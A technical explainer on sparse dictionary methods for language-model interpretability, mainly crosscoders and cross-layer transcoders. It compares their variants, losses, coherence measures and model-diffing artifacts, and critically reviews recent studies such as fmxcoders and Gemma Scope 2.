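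The summed penalty can also make a concept shared by two models look exclusive to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the penalty can shrink a latent's decoder to zero in one model even though the concept is present there. Newer crosscoders often replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the latents with the largest $z_i\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|$ across a batch of tokens.

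### Which layers a latent can read

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, because its latents read from every layer, including layers later than some of those they reconstruct. Other variants restrict this:

| Variant | Each latent reads from | Each latent reconstructs | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | the same layers | describing which features are present and where |
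| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones | tracing circuits through the residual stream |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only outputs computed after that point | modeling what the MLPs compute |

Usage of the term "causal" varies somewhat. Barez and colleagues call a crosscoder causal if it reads only from the current layer and earlier ones, so a latent can still read from several layers.

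An acausal latent can't serve as a step in a circuit. Its activation may depend on layer 18, so it can't be the cause of anything at layer 5. It is also awkward to use in experiments, because its activation is known only after the model has run the token through every layer. To remove the latent, researchers have to run the model again and decide where to subtract it. If a feature persists across layers at strength 1 and they subtract it at two of them, its strength in the stream ends up at −1.

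A weakly causal latent has a definite place in the computation. Suppose latent $j$ reads at layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and latent $i$ reads at layer 10. If latent $i$ responds to latent $j$'s contribution at layer 10, we can attribute latent $i$'s activation directly to latent $j$, without following copies through the layers in between.

This shortcut can mislead. If layers 2 to 9 amplify the feature, they contribute to its strength at layer 10, but the circuit leaves them out. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from how the model actually works.

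Strictly causal crosscoders can represent the computation of MLPs but not of attention. Lindsey and colleagues considered treating the attention patterns as given, and also combining these crosscoders with weakly causal ones for attention outputs. The cross-layer transcoder is the variant that reads activations before one MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

### The comparison with 18 separate SAEs

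Lindsey and colleagues compared 18 separate SAEs with one shared dictionary, an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer had a similar weight in the loss. For each compute budget, they varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best combination.

Merging copies of a feature doesn't lower the summed penalty, so merging alone can't explain the crosscoder's lower loss at an equal number of latents. The gain must come mostly from the latents that merging frees for other features.

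At large compute budgets, the crosscoder still needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Each of its latents takes 18 times as much compute to train, so if both had trained on the same number of tokens, the crosscoder would have needed about a ninth as many latents. *Crosscoder*, a set of rough notes on the experiment, puts the reduction in latents at about eightfold.

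The crosscoder's clearest advantage is its much lower L0 across the whole model. The loss doesn't reflect this because it adds a penalty for each layer at which a latent is present. In the two-layer example, the penalty is 5 for both methods, but the crosscoder has two active latents and the SAEs have three.

Lindsey and colleagues hoped to save compute by limiting each latent to a window of $K$ neighboring layers. Setting $K = 1$ gives separate SAEs, and $K = 18$ gives the full crosscoder. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller full one with the same compute. The loss changed roughly linearly with $K$. If most features spanned only five or so layers, wider windows would have brought little further benefit, so this result suggests that feature spans vary widely, with no typical length.

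Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as acausal ones to reach the same loss. One likely reason is that each latent reads from a single layer. A feature that forms gradually may be too weak to detect at an early layer, but a latent that reads from a later layer can't reconstruct the earlier ones. Such a feature may therefore need several latents.

The weakly causal crosscoder needed more latents than the acausal one to reach the same loss, but it used slightly less compute. It still used slightly more than separate SAEs. In an 18-layer model, an acausal latent has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors. A weakly causal latent has one encoder vector and, if the reading layers are spread evenly, an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. Each latent therefore needs about 3.4 times less compute, which roughly offsets the larger number of latents. Most of the compute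 goes to decoding, and software that skips inactive latents could reduce this a lot. Lindsey and colleagues think weakly causal crosscoders might then need less compute than separate SAEs.

### Latents that peak, fade and turn

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across layers, scaling each latent's maximum to 1. Most latents peak at one layer and are weaker before and after it. Some drop off suddenly, but many fade gradually, and many have a substantial norm at most or all layers.

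The summed penalty can make features look more concentrated than they are, so these curves don't directly show how strong the features are. For example, a feature might have strengths 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 at five layers. By the calculation above, with $\lambda = 1$ the latent contributes 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. After rescaling the peak to 1, the latent's norm is 0.2 in the layers next to the peak, although the feature is at 60 percent of its maximum there.

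Rescaling the activations of each layer also affects the curves. If the stream grew by 4.5 percent per layer, as in the middle of GPT-2 XL, the decoder norm of a feature that merely persists would halve in about 16 layers. We would therefore expect such a feature's curve to decline slowly after its peak.

The norms also describe only where a latent writes, not the one or two layers on which, according to *fmxcoders*, its activation mostly depends.

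Lindsey and colleagues measured drift by comparing the directions of each latent's decoder columns at different layers. One example latent keeps a stable direction wherever its norm is large. Another changes direction about as fast as its norm shrinks, and a third keeps a large norm throughout the model while its direction changes rapidly. Across 36 randomly chosen latents, directions were much more similar between layers than chance would predict, but most still drifted substantially, even at layers where the norm remained high.

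Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream doesn't carry these features unchanged. But a multi-step circuit can look like drift when its features are active on the same tokens. If a later layer adds a Denmark feature of equal strength, perpendicular to a persisting Copenhagen feature, the direction of a latent that includes both will turn by 45 degrees, even though the Copenhagen feature hasn't moved. Some of the measured drift could therefore be new content that reliably accompanies an old feature.

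Lindsey and colleagues noted that the gradual rise before the peak could come from cross-layer superposition or from amplification. A crosscoder learns only from activations, so it would turn out the same in either case. They therefore called for circuit analysis, which could show whether the later layer depends on what the earlier one wrote.

They did not systematically test whether the latents were interpretable. Their impression was that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, and that those peaking at a particular layer resembled the latents of an SAE trained on that layer.

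### What an MLP adds

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output, which can show which features the MLP creates. Its latents read only from the stream, like a transcoder's, but reconstruct both the stream and the MLP's output.

They then calculated what share of each latent's decoder norm was on the output side. The latents fell into three clear groups. Some were present almost only in the stream before the MLP, some almost only in its output, and the rest in both. Those found almost only in the output presumably represent features the MLP has newly computed.

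Because the encoder reads only the earlier stream, we can also calculate how much earlier latents contribute to such a new latent, as with transcoders. One new latent responds to words that express uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs are latents for individual words of this kind in specific contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw specific cases feed into a more abstract concept in this way, as we would expect in a multi-step circuit.

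Latents present both before and after the MLP are harder to interpret. Their two directions are only weakly correlated, which could mean either that the same feature has changed direction or that a different feature is active on the same tokens.

The penalty may have sharpened the division into three groups, since the summed version tends to remove small decoder norms. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same three groups in artificial data that contained shared and exclusive features. This shows that a crosscoder can recover such groups when they exist, but not that an MLP's features fall into groups this distinct.

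### Replications on small models

The original experiments were preliminary and used Anthropic's own models. In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) trained acausal crosscoders on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. They released the code and weights, and all their training and experiments ran in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

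Their crosscoders had 3,072 latents and covered five points in the residual stream. On average, 14 to 17 latents were active per token, and fewer than 2 percent of all latents were never active. The crosscoders left 13 to 21 percent of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share was 3.5 to 4.5 times as large at the last layer as at the first, so a good average can hide poor reconstruction of the late layers. Replacing one unusual coordinate of the residual stream with its average harmed the model's predictions 30 times as much as doing the same to a typical coordinate.

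*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained acausal crosscoders on the same model at 17 points, before and after its attention sublayers and MLPs. These crosscoders recovered more than 90 percent of the loss in the first layer but 13 percent in the last, whereas those of Soligo and colleagues recovered more than 80 percent at every layer.

Part of this gap probably comes from the baselines. The 13 percent is measured against zeroing a single MLP, and the 80 percent against zeroing the whole residual stream at that point. Zeroing the stream does far more damage, so the same reconstruction error looks smaller.

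*Interactions between crosscoder features* also examines how latents combine inside an MLP. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of all the active latents, so its output isn't just the sum of their separate effects. On average, the latent that contributed most to a neuron made up only 30 percent of the total size of the contributions. Keeping only that latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved just 10 percent of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction.

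They then added a training penalty on every contribution except the largest, which raised the largest latent's share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. At one setting, keeping only the largest latent at each neuron preserved 63 percent of the recovered loss. An ordinary crosscoder can therefore describe the activations at every layer fairly well while explaining little about how the MLPs turn one layer's features into the next layer's.

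Crosscoders are not always this easy to train on larger models. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a search for cross-layer superposition in Gemma 2 2B that stopped for lack of a usable crosscoder.

Researchers have also used crosscoders to compare versions of a model rather than its layers. Lindsey and colleagues used one with a million latents to compare a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, and found between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each version. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of one model at different stages of training to track when features form.

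### Gemma Scope 2

The largest open release is *Gemma Scope 2*, for which McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders on every size of Gemma 3. The crosscoders have about 64,000 to a million latents and a target L0 of 50 or 150. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data to produce the whole release, including the single-layer dictionaries.

Each crosscoder covers only four layers, at roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the model's depth. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. A latent can therefore connect a feature at layer 9 with the same feature at layer 17, but it can't show which of the layers in between strengthened the feature or changed its direction.

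One obstacle to covering more layers is the memory and compute required. If the number of latents grows in proportion to the number of layers and every latent has a decoder for each later layer, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute grows at the same rate unless the software skips inactive latents. McDougall and colleagues skipped them, so compute grew roughly linearly, but they still had to divide the decoder weights among many devices.

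To save more compute, they started training from finished single-layer SAEs. Joining latents from the four SAEs produced many duplicates, because different layers had latents for roughly the same concept. They therefore selected latents from the earliest layer first and, for each one, excluded the later latents whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector. They then lowered the target L0 gradually over 50,000 training steps.

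By the end of training, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what a crosscoder needs to learn. But a crosscoder that starts from single-layer latents may stay close to them because training settles on a nearby solution. Training another crosscoder from a random start and checking whether it finds the same latents would help separate these explanations.

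## Whether crosscoder latents draw on many layers and are cleaner

*fmxcoders*, a study from May 2026, measures how many layers crosscoder latents depend on and finds that it is usually one or two. Training allows this because it doesn't force a latent to use every layer available to it. The finding differs from the usual account of crosscoders, which Barez and colleagues still gave in November 2026, that a single latent captures a pattern shared by several layers and so removes duplicates.

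### Where a latent writes and what it reads

The study compares two measures. Norm coherence comes from the decoder. If $d^\ell_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d^\ell_i\|_2}{\max_\ell \|d^\ell_i\|_2}.$$

Functional coherence comes from an experiment on the crosscoder's input. The researchers set one layer's activations to zero, leave the others intact and record how much the latent's activation changes. If $z_i(h)$ is the activation on the full input and $z_i(h_{-\ell})$ the activation without layer $\ell$, then

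$$S^\ell_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{z_i(h)-z_i(h_{-\ell})}{z_i(h)+\epsilon}\right|, \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell_i}{\max_\ell S^\ell_i},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both measures run from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to the number of layers.

If a latent in a crosscoder over eight layers has a decoder column of norm 1 at each layer, its norm coherence is 8/1 = 8. If removing layer 4 changes its activation by 80 percent on average, removing layer 3 or layer 5 changes it by 10 percent each, and removing any other layer has no effect, its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 1.25. This latent reads mostly from layer 4, even though it writes equally to all eight layers.

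Standard crosscoders resemble this example. The team trained them on the residual stream at eight consecutive middle layers of four models, with 16,384 latents and an average of 64 active per token. Norm coherence averaged more than 7, while functional coherence averaged about 2.

The even spread of decoder norms differs from Lindsey and colleagues' results, in which most latents peaked at one layer and faded on either side. Their crosscoder covered all 18 layers of a model and had a penalty on decoder norms. The newer crosscoders cover only neighboring layers and use BatchTopK, which doesn't directly penalize a latent for writing to one more layer.

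A feature can span many layers even if its latent has low functional coherence. Suppose a feature persists at strength 1 through all eight layers. One encoder could read it from layer 4 alone, and another could read an eighth of it from each layer. Both give an activation of 1 and, with the same decoder, the same reconstruction, but functional coherence is 1 for the first and 8 for the second. Weakly causal crosscoders, which suit circuit tracing, have a functional coherence of exactly 1 by design.

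The experiment also changes only the crosscoder's input and leaves the language model unchanged, so it can show which copies of a feature a latent reads, but not which layers computed the feature.

### Two proposed causes and two fixes

*fmxcoders* attributes the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. First, every layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and the reconstruction loss sums a separate term for each layer. The team argues that nothing then pushes a latent to represent the same feature at different layers. This is a little too strong, because the layers share the latent's activation, so all its decoder columns are used on the same tokens. Second, the loss is the same whether a latent reads from one layer or eight, as in the example of the two encoders.

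The fix for separate matrices is tensor factorization. The encoder weight that connects coordinate $j$ of the stream at layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell),$$

where $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_\ell$ are matrices belonging to the coordinate, the latent and the layer, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same form. Every latent uses the same eight matrices $C_\ell$, so a training step that changes how one latent reads a layer also changes how the others read it.

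The team sized these matrices to keep the total number of parameters about the same. On Pythia-410M, $B_i$ has 302 rows and 27 columns, so each latent still has 8,154 encoder weights of its own, against 8,192 in a standard crosscoder. The factorization therefore probably rules out few patterns of weights and mainly changes how training arrives at them. Tighter factorizations didn't help either. With an eighth of the parameters, the reconstruction error more than doubled, probing scores fell, and functional coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1.

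The fix for narrow reading is random layer masking. For each training token, the method sets each layer's activations to zero with probability $p$, and the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At the team's usual setting of $p = 0.05$, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer. If a latent reads from only one layer and that layer is masked, the latent fails at every layer it writes to.

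Neither fix alone raised functional coherence, but together they doubled it to about 4. According to the team, this is because masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the weights on layers a latent already uses. One likely reason is that a latent whose only source has been masked is inactive on that token, so it gets no gradient that could lead it to read from another layer. With factorized weights, updates to other latents can still change how it reads.

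### Reconstruction and probing on four models

An fmxcoder is a crosscoder with factorized weights, with or without masking. The table gives its squared reconstruction error, then its F1 score on sparse probing with a single latent. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and the score is averaged over six tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, $p=0.05$ |
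|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

Fmxcoders have about 25 to 50 percent less error than standard crosscoders and much better probing scores. The comparison with SAEs is less one-sided than the study's abstract suggests. On Gemma, the SAE has about 22 percent less error than the better fmxcoder. On GPT-2, the standard crosscoder already beats the SAE at probing, although the abstract says standard crosscoders fall short of SAEs. Most of that lead comes from identifying languages, where the crosscoder scores 85.0 and the SAE 67.4. On the other five tasks, the SAE is ahead by about one point on average.

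The SAE column also comes from a single layer of each model, with settings taken from *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by largely the same team. For Gemma, that layer is 19, although the crosscoders cover layers 9 to 16. Raw errors at different layers are hard to compare because the residual stream's magnitude varies. On GPT-2, for example, the unmasked fmxcoder has 40 percent less squared error than the SAE but explains only one percentage point more of the variance (93.6 percent against 92.6).

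The comparison puts the crosscoders at a disadvantage in one respect. Each crosscoder has 64 active latents for eight layers, while the SAE has 64 for one layer. Eight such SAEs, one per layer, would use 512.

The comparison also depends on the type of SAE. The baseline uses BatchTopK, but Koromilas and colleagues also trained plain TopK SAEs on the same layers. These keep the 64 largest latents on every token and score 67.1 on GPT-2, 71.2 on Pythia-410M, 75.9 on Pythia-1.4B and 67.7 on Gemma. The unmasked fmxcoder scores higher than the TopK SAEs on all four models, but the masked one scores lower than they do on both Pythia models.

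*fmxcoders* also uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart a latent's activations are on positive and negative examples. On Gemma, this distance is 198.7 × 10⁻³ for the unmasked fmxcoder and 0.2 × 10⁻³ for the standard crosscoder. This large ratio is hard to interpret because the distance depends on the scale of the activations, which training does not fix.

### Latents that a judge finds meaningful

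The claim that latents spanning more layers are cleaner rests mainly on what those latents respond to. The team ranked the latents of a masked fmxcoder on Gemma by functional coherence and examined both extremes. Latents with scores near 7 responded to verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded"), US states and cities, or supernatural beings. Those with scores of 1.0 responded to digits, closing braces or short fragments of words. Norm coherence hardly differed between the two groups.

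To test this more widely, the team had GPT-4o-mini score the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. A latent counted as semantic if the tokens shared a meaning, and as surface-level if they shared only a form, such as punctuation. Latents without a clear verdict counted as neither.

| Model | Standard crosscoder: semantic / surface | Masked fmxcoder: semantic / surface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 / 2,948 | 2,045 / 5,934 |
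| Pythia-410M | 128 / 3,184 | 1,324 / 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 / 8,693 | 1,195 / 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 / 6,624 | 3,319 / 4,153 |

The number of semantic latents rises by a factor of 3 to 13, but surface latents remain the majority on every model. On Pythia-410M, the fmxcoder gains almost five surface latents for every additional semantic one.

The judging has some weaknesses. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini listed "US states and cities" and negative-emotion words as perfect examples of a semantic latent, and digits and closing braces as examples of surface patterns. These are nearly the same categories the team presents as typical of high and low coherence. The judge also saw only the strongest activations, so its verdicts don't show whether a description predicts when the latent will be active on new text. The team acknowledges that cheap judges are unreliable at telling shared meaning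 from shared grammar.

A more basic problem is that the comparison includes only the masked fmxcoder and the standard crosscoder, so we can't tell whether the extra semantic latents come from masking, which raises coherence, or from factorization, which doesn't.

### Scores fall as coherence rises

The two fixes do differ in their probing results, and the more coherent latents score worse. Factorization alone gives the best probing score on every model, with functional coherence still at about 2. Adding masking doubles coherence but lowers the scores by 5 to 9 points. On Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 0.1 steadily increased coherence and raised reconstruction error by only about 5 percent, but it lowered probing scores by up to 14 points.

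So the abstract combines gains that no single variant achieves. The 10 to 30 point improvement in probing comes from the unmasked fmxcoder, while the doubled coherence comes from the masked one, which improves probing by 6 to 24 points.

Each result comes from a single training run. But the drops from masking are larger than the noise Chanin estimated for a similar test, and they occur on all four models, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

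Single-layer dictionaries are further evidence that coherence doesn't cause the probing gain. Koromilas and colleagues trained an SAE on one layer but let its decoder add terms for pairs and triples of active latents, using a small projection that all latents share. Such a decoder can represent "Starbucks" as a combination of latents for stars and coffee. The best of these SAEs had probing scores of 78.0 on GPT-2, 77.3 on Pythia-410M and 81.9 on Pythia-1.4B, which are similar to or higher than the unmasked fmxcoder's. On Gemma they reached only 69.4, though at a different layer. An SAE has a functional coherence of 1 by definition, so much of the probing gain is possible without reading from any other layer.

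A latent doesn't need to draw on many layers to be meaningful. The single-layer SAEs that Balcells and colleagues studied have latents for panic, Estonia and legal evidence. If a functional coherence of 1 made a latent superficial, single-layer SAEs would contain little besides detectors for digits and punctuation.

The team interprets the trade-off differently, as a choice between better probing and latents that span more layers. That may be sensible if someone needs a latent that still works when one layer's activations are missing or unusual. But it makes coherence a goal in itself rather than the reason latents become cleaner.

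### What masking rewards

Masking could raise coherence by helping a crosscoder find features that really span layers, or by making latents read from more layers regardless of the features. The two encoders from earlier show how the latter can happen. With $p = 0.05$, the encoder that reads only layer 4 loses its input on 5 percent of tokens and then gets all eight layers wrong, for an expected squared error of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. The encoder that reads an eighth from each layer has an expected squared error of 0.07. Masking therefore favors the encoder that reads from every layer, even though both found the same feature and work equally well on complete inputs.

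Mild masking shouldn't eliminate local features, because a latent for a feature that exists at only one layer fails on 5 percent of tokens and is still useful on the rest. So at this setting, much of the rise in coherence could come from latents that read persistent features from more of their copies.

Multi-step circuits are a greater worry. Suppose the model uses a Copenhagen feature at layer 8 to compute a Denmark feature at layer 9. When training masks layer 9, the crosscoder still has to reconstruct the Denmark feature there, and the best remaining evidence for it at layer 8 is the Copenhagen feature. Training therefore rewards a latent that predicts Denmark from Copenhagen. Such a latent would have high functional coherence because it merged two steps of a computation.

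A test on artificial data could show how often this happens, since the experimenters would know which features span layers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran this kind of test for a related problem, how to find latents exclusive to one of two models. Standard crosscoders tend to miss these latents, so theirs reserves part of the dictionary for each model in advance.

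On data with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts. They usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and some of which matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. For masking, there is no comparable count of how many cross-layer latents are real.

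### Whether most features are local

Alternatively, standard crosscoders may have low functional coherence because most features are local, in which case a score of 2 would be roughly correct. This has some support from earlier research, which traced specific facts to neurons at identifiable layers, and from the SAE trained on all layers at once, in which most latents were active at only one layer on any given token. If these results are typical, masking makes the dictionary less faithful to the model's real structure.

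The high norm coherence of standard crosscoders suggests otherwise. If a feature existed at only one layer, writing it to the other seven would add error there, and training should shrink those decoder columns. We would expect a latent for a persistent feature to write to many layers but read from few, because the feature is present in most of the eight layers and the latent reads it wherever it is easiest to detect.

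However, averages over all latents could include many that have hardly trained. These latents also have a norm coherence close to 8, because decoder columns start out random and nearly equal in length. Reporting norm coherence only for latents that contribute substantially to the reconstruction would show whether the result depends on barely trained latents.

The stream also changes slowly across eight neighboring layers in the middle of a model, so features should look more persistent there than over the full depth. The team lists the full depth, other kinds of sparsity and larger dictionaries as untested. It also did not test whether a second training run finds the same latents or whether changing those latents has the predicted effects in the model, which are two of the five tests of a cleaner unit.

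### Misleading norms in comparisons of two models

Decoder norms have also misled researchers who use crosscoders to compare two models. These researchers usually classify a latent as exclusive to one model if its decoder column for the other is close to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* tested this criterion on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. When the crosscoder was trained with the summed penalty on decoder norms, most of the 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model were not exclusive to it.

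One cause is the shrinkage described earlier. The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and one or more others for the base model. The summed penalty doesn't discourage this, since it can be exactly the same for two exclusive latents as for one shared latent. For the same reason, a crosscoder over several layers could split a persistent feature into one latent for early layers and another for late ones.

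To detect these cases, the researchers take a latent's chat direction and find the scale $\beta$ at which it best explains each model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta\, z_{i,t}\, d^{\text{chat}}_i - h^{\text{base}}_t\|_2^2 .$$

The ratio of $\beta^{\text{base}}$ to $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 if the latent is exclusive to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Applying the same fit separately to the reconstruction and to its error shows whether decoupling or shrinkage made a shared latent look exclusive. A similar check could be useful across layers, although direction drift would complicate it.

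BatchTopK largely removed both problems. The researchers confirmed this by adding latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. Among the 3,176 latents whose norms looked most specific to the chat model, the upper half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, measured by KL divergence over the first nine tokens, and the lower half closed 6 percent. With the summed penalty, ranking latents by their norms didn't identify the ones that mattered. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) chose BatchTopK for its own crosscoders because of these artifacts.

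Latents can also look shared because their norms are similar, even when their directions in the two models have little in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two five-layer models trained separately from scratch, an ordinary transformer and one that sent each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared because their norms were similar in both models, but the cosine similarity between each latent's two directions was near zero. The paper takes this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. However, separately trained models have no reason to use the same directions, so the low similarity alone doesn't prove that a latent represents different things in each model.

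BatchTopK makes norms a better guide to which layers a latent writes to. But the crosscoders in *fmxcoders* already use BatchTopK, and their norms still don't indicate how few layers the latents read from.

### Interactions inside an MLP

Even a latent that reads and writes at the right layers may not be a useful unit of computation, because its effect in the next MLP can depend on which other latents are active. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, from June 2026, measures this dependence by how well a crosscoder could support a mathematical proof about the model.

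This approach is called compact proofs. Anyone can prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but that proof is as long as the computation. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a nearly as tight bound on its performance with less computation. The length of the proof and the tightness of its bound therefore measure the quality of an explanation of the model.

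A proof based on a crosscoder would go through the model layer by layer. Let $e_\ell$ be a bound on the distance between the model's activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. If $f_\ell$ is the computation that layer $\ell$ performs, then

$$e_\ell = K_\ell\, e_{\ell-1} + \|f_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - \hat h_\ell\| .$$

The constant $K_\ell$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The last term is the new error at this layer, which is the difference between the layer's output on the previous reconstruction and the crosscoder's next reconstruction.

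To bound the new error cheaply, the proof treats each MLP neuron as if it responded only to its dominant latent, the one that contributes most to its input on that token. Every other latent $j$ then adds a possible error at neuron $k$ of

$$I_k(j) = \frac{\|w^{\text{out}}_k\|}{N}\,\big|z_j\,(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot d_j)\big| .$$

The study uses this quantity to measure interaction, where $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $d_j$ is the latent's decoder column before the MLP, and $N$ adjusts for the size of the stream.

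Suppose five latents contribute 3, −2.5, −2, 1.5 and 1 to a neuron. The absolute values of these contributions add up to 10, so the dominant latent accounts for 30 percent, which is the average share in the standard crosscoders. The neuron's input is the sum of the contributions, 1, but the dominant latent alone would suggest 3. Even an accurate description of that latent would therefore not predict what the neuron does.

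The bounds are useful for a single MLP, but for a whole model they are so loose that they would hold even if the model performed badly. The other four latents in the example sum to −2, but the proof ignores cancellation and has to allow for an error of 7. Each layer also multiplies the error from the layer before. If every layer added 0.1 and could stretch distances threefold, the bound would be 0.1 after the first layer and 4.0 after the fourth. The team has also not worked out a complete bound for attention or normalization.

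The training penalty described earlier reduces these interactions, but it also increases reconstruction loss once the dominant latent's share passes 60 percent. Raising the share to 80 percent increased the loss by about 20 percent, and raising it to 92 percent increased the loss by about 25 percent. In the second layer, the crosscoder trained at the 80 percent setting also preserved only half as much of the model's performance as an ordinary crosscoder did. The trade-off between share and reconstruction loss looked similar on Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

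The penalty that concentrated each neuron's input on one latent barely affected how easy the latents were to describe. GPT-4o described each latent, then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. It recognized 88 percent of activating passages with the penalty and 90 percent without, and false alarms were equally rare. Without the penalty, the latents were about as readable but their roles in the computation were much more complicated, so readable latents can still be poor units of computation.

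The penalized crosscoder also contained near-duplicate latents. One responded to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after "One day", and their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9992. Sharing latents across layers therefore doesn't stop a dictionary from splitting one feature into separate latents for different contexts.

As with masking, the penalty could impose a structure that the model lacks. As a control, the team used a small transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed value and whose workings researchers already understand. Each of its neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both, so the penalty should not be able to assign most of a neuron's input to one latent. The reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant latent's share passed 60 percent, whereas in the story-writing model the share could reach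 92 percent without such a rise.

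## Cross-layer transcoders: one dictionary for the computation of many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) models the computation that MLPs perform rather than the activations at each layer. Each latent reads one MLP's input and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used CLTs to trace how a language model arrives at a particular next word, and later work on CLTs largely follows their design.

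### Read at one layer, write to many

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ the MLP's output. The CLT's latents at layer $\ell$ have the activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell),$$

where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The prediction for each MLP adds up contributions from the latents at its own layer and all earlier layers:

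$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

In a four-layer model, a latent at layer 2 has one encoder vector and three decoder vectors, one each for layers 2, 3 and 4. As in a crosscoder, the decoder vectors can differ in direction and length.

A single latent can therefore cover several of the patterns in the two-MLP examples. If the MLPs write $0.6\,\phi$ and $0.4\,\phi$, a latent at layer 1 can predict both parts. If the feature drifts because MLP 2 writes $-0.2\,\phi + 0.6\,\chi$, the latent's second decoder vector can point in that direction. A feature that persists needs only one decoder vector, since no later MLP writes it again.

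Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs cover 17 layers. The largest had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million latents, 235 active and an error of 21.7 percent. Some latents write mainly to one or a few layers and others write strongly all the way to the last, but most fall in between.

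### A penalty that favors merging

The training loss adds the reconstruction errors of all MLPs to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|D^\ell_i\|\,a^\ell_i\big).$$

Here $D^\ell_i$ is all the decoder vectors of latent $i$ joined end to end into one vector, and $c$ is a constant that the researchers choose. The penalty uses the joint norm that crosscoders can also use, but puts it inside a tanh, which rises almost linearly at first and then flattens out at 1. A strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the loss however many layers it writes to, so the penalty is close to a count of active latents.

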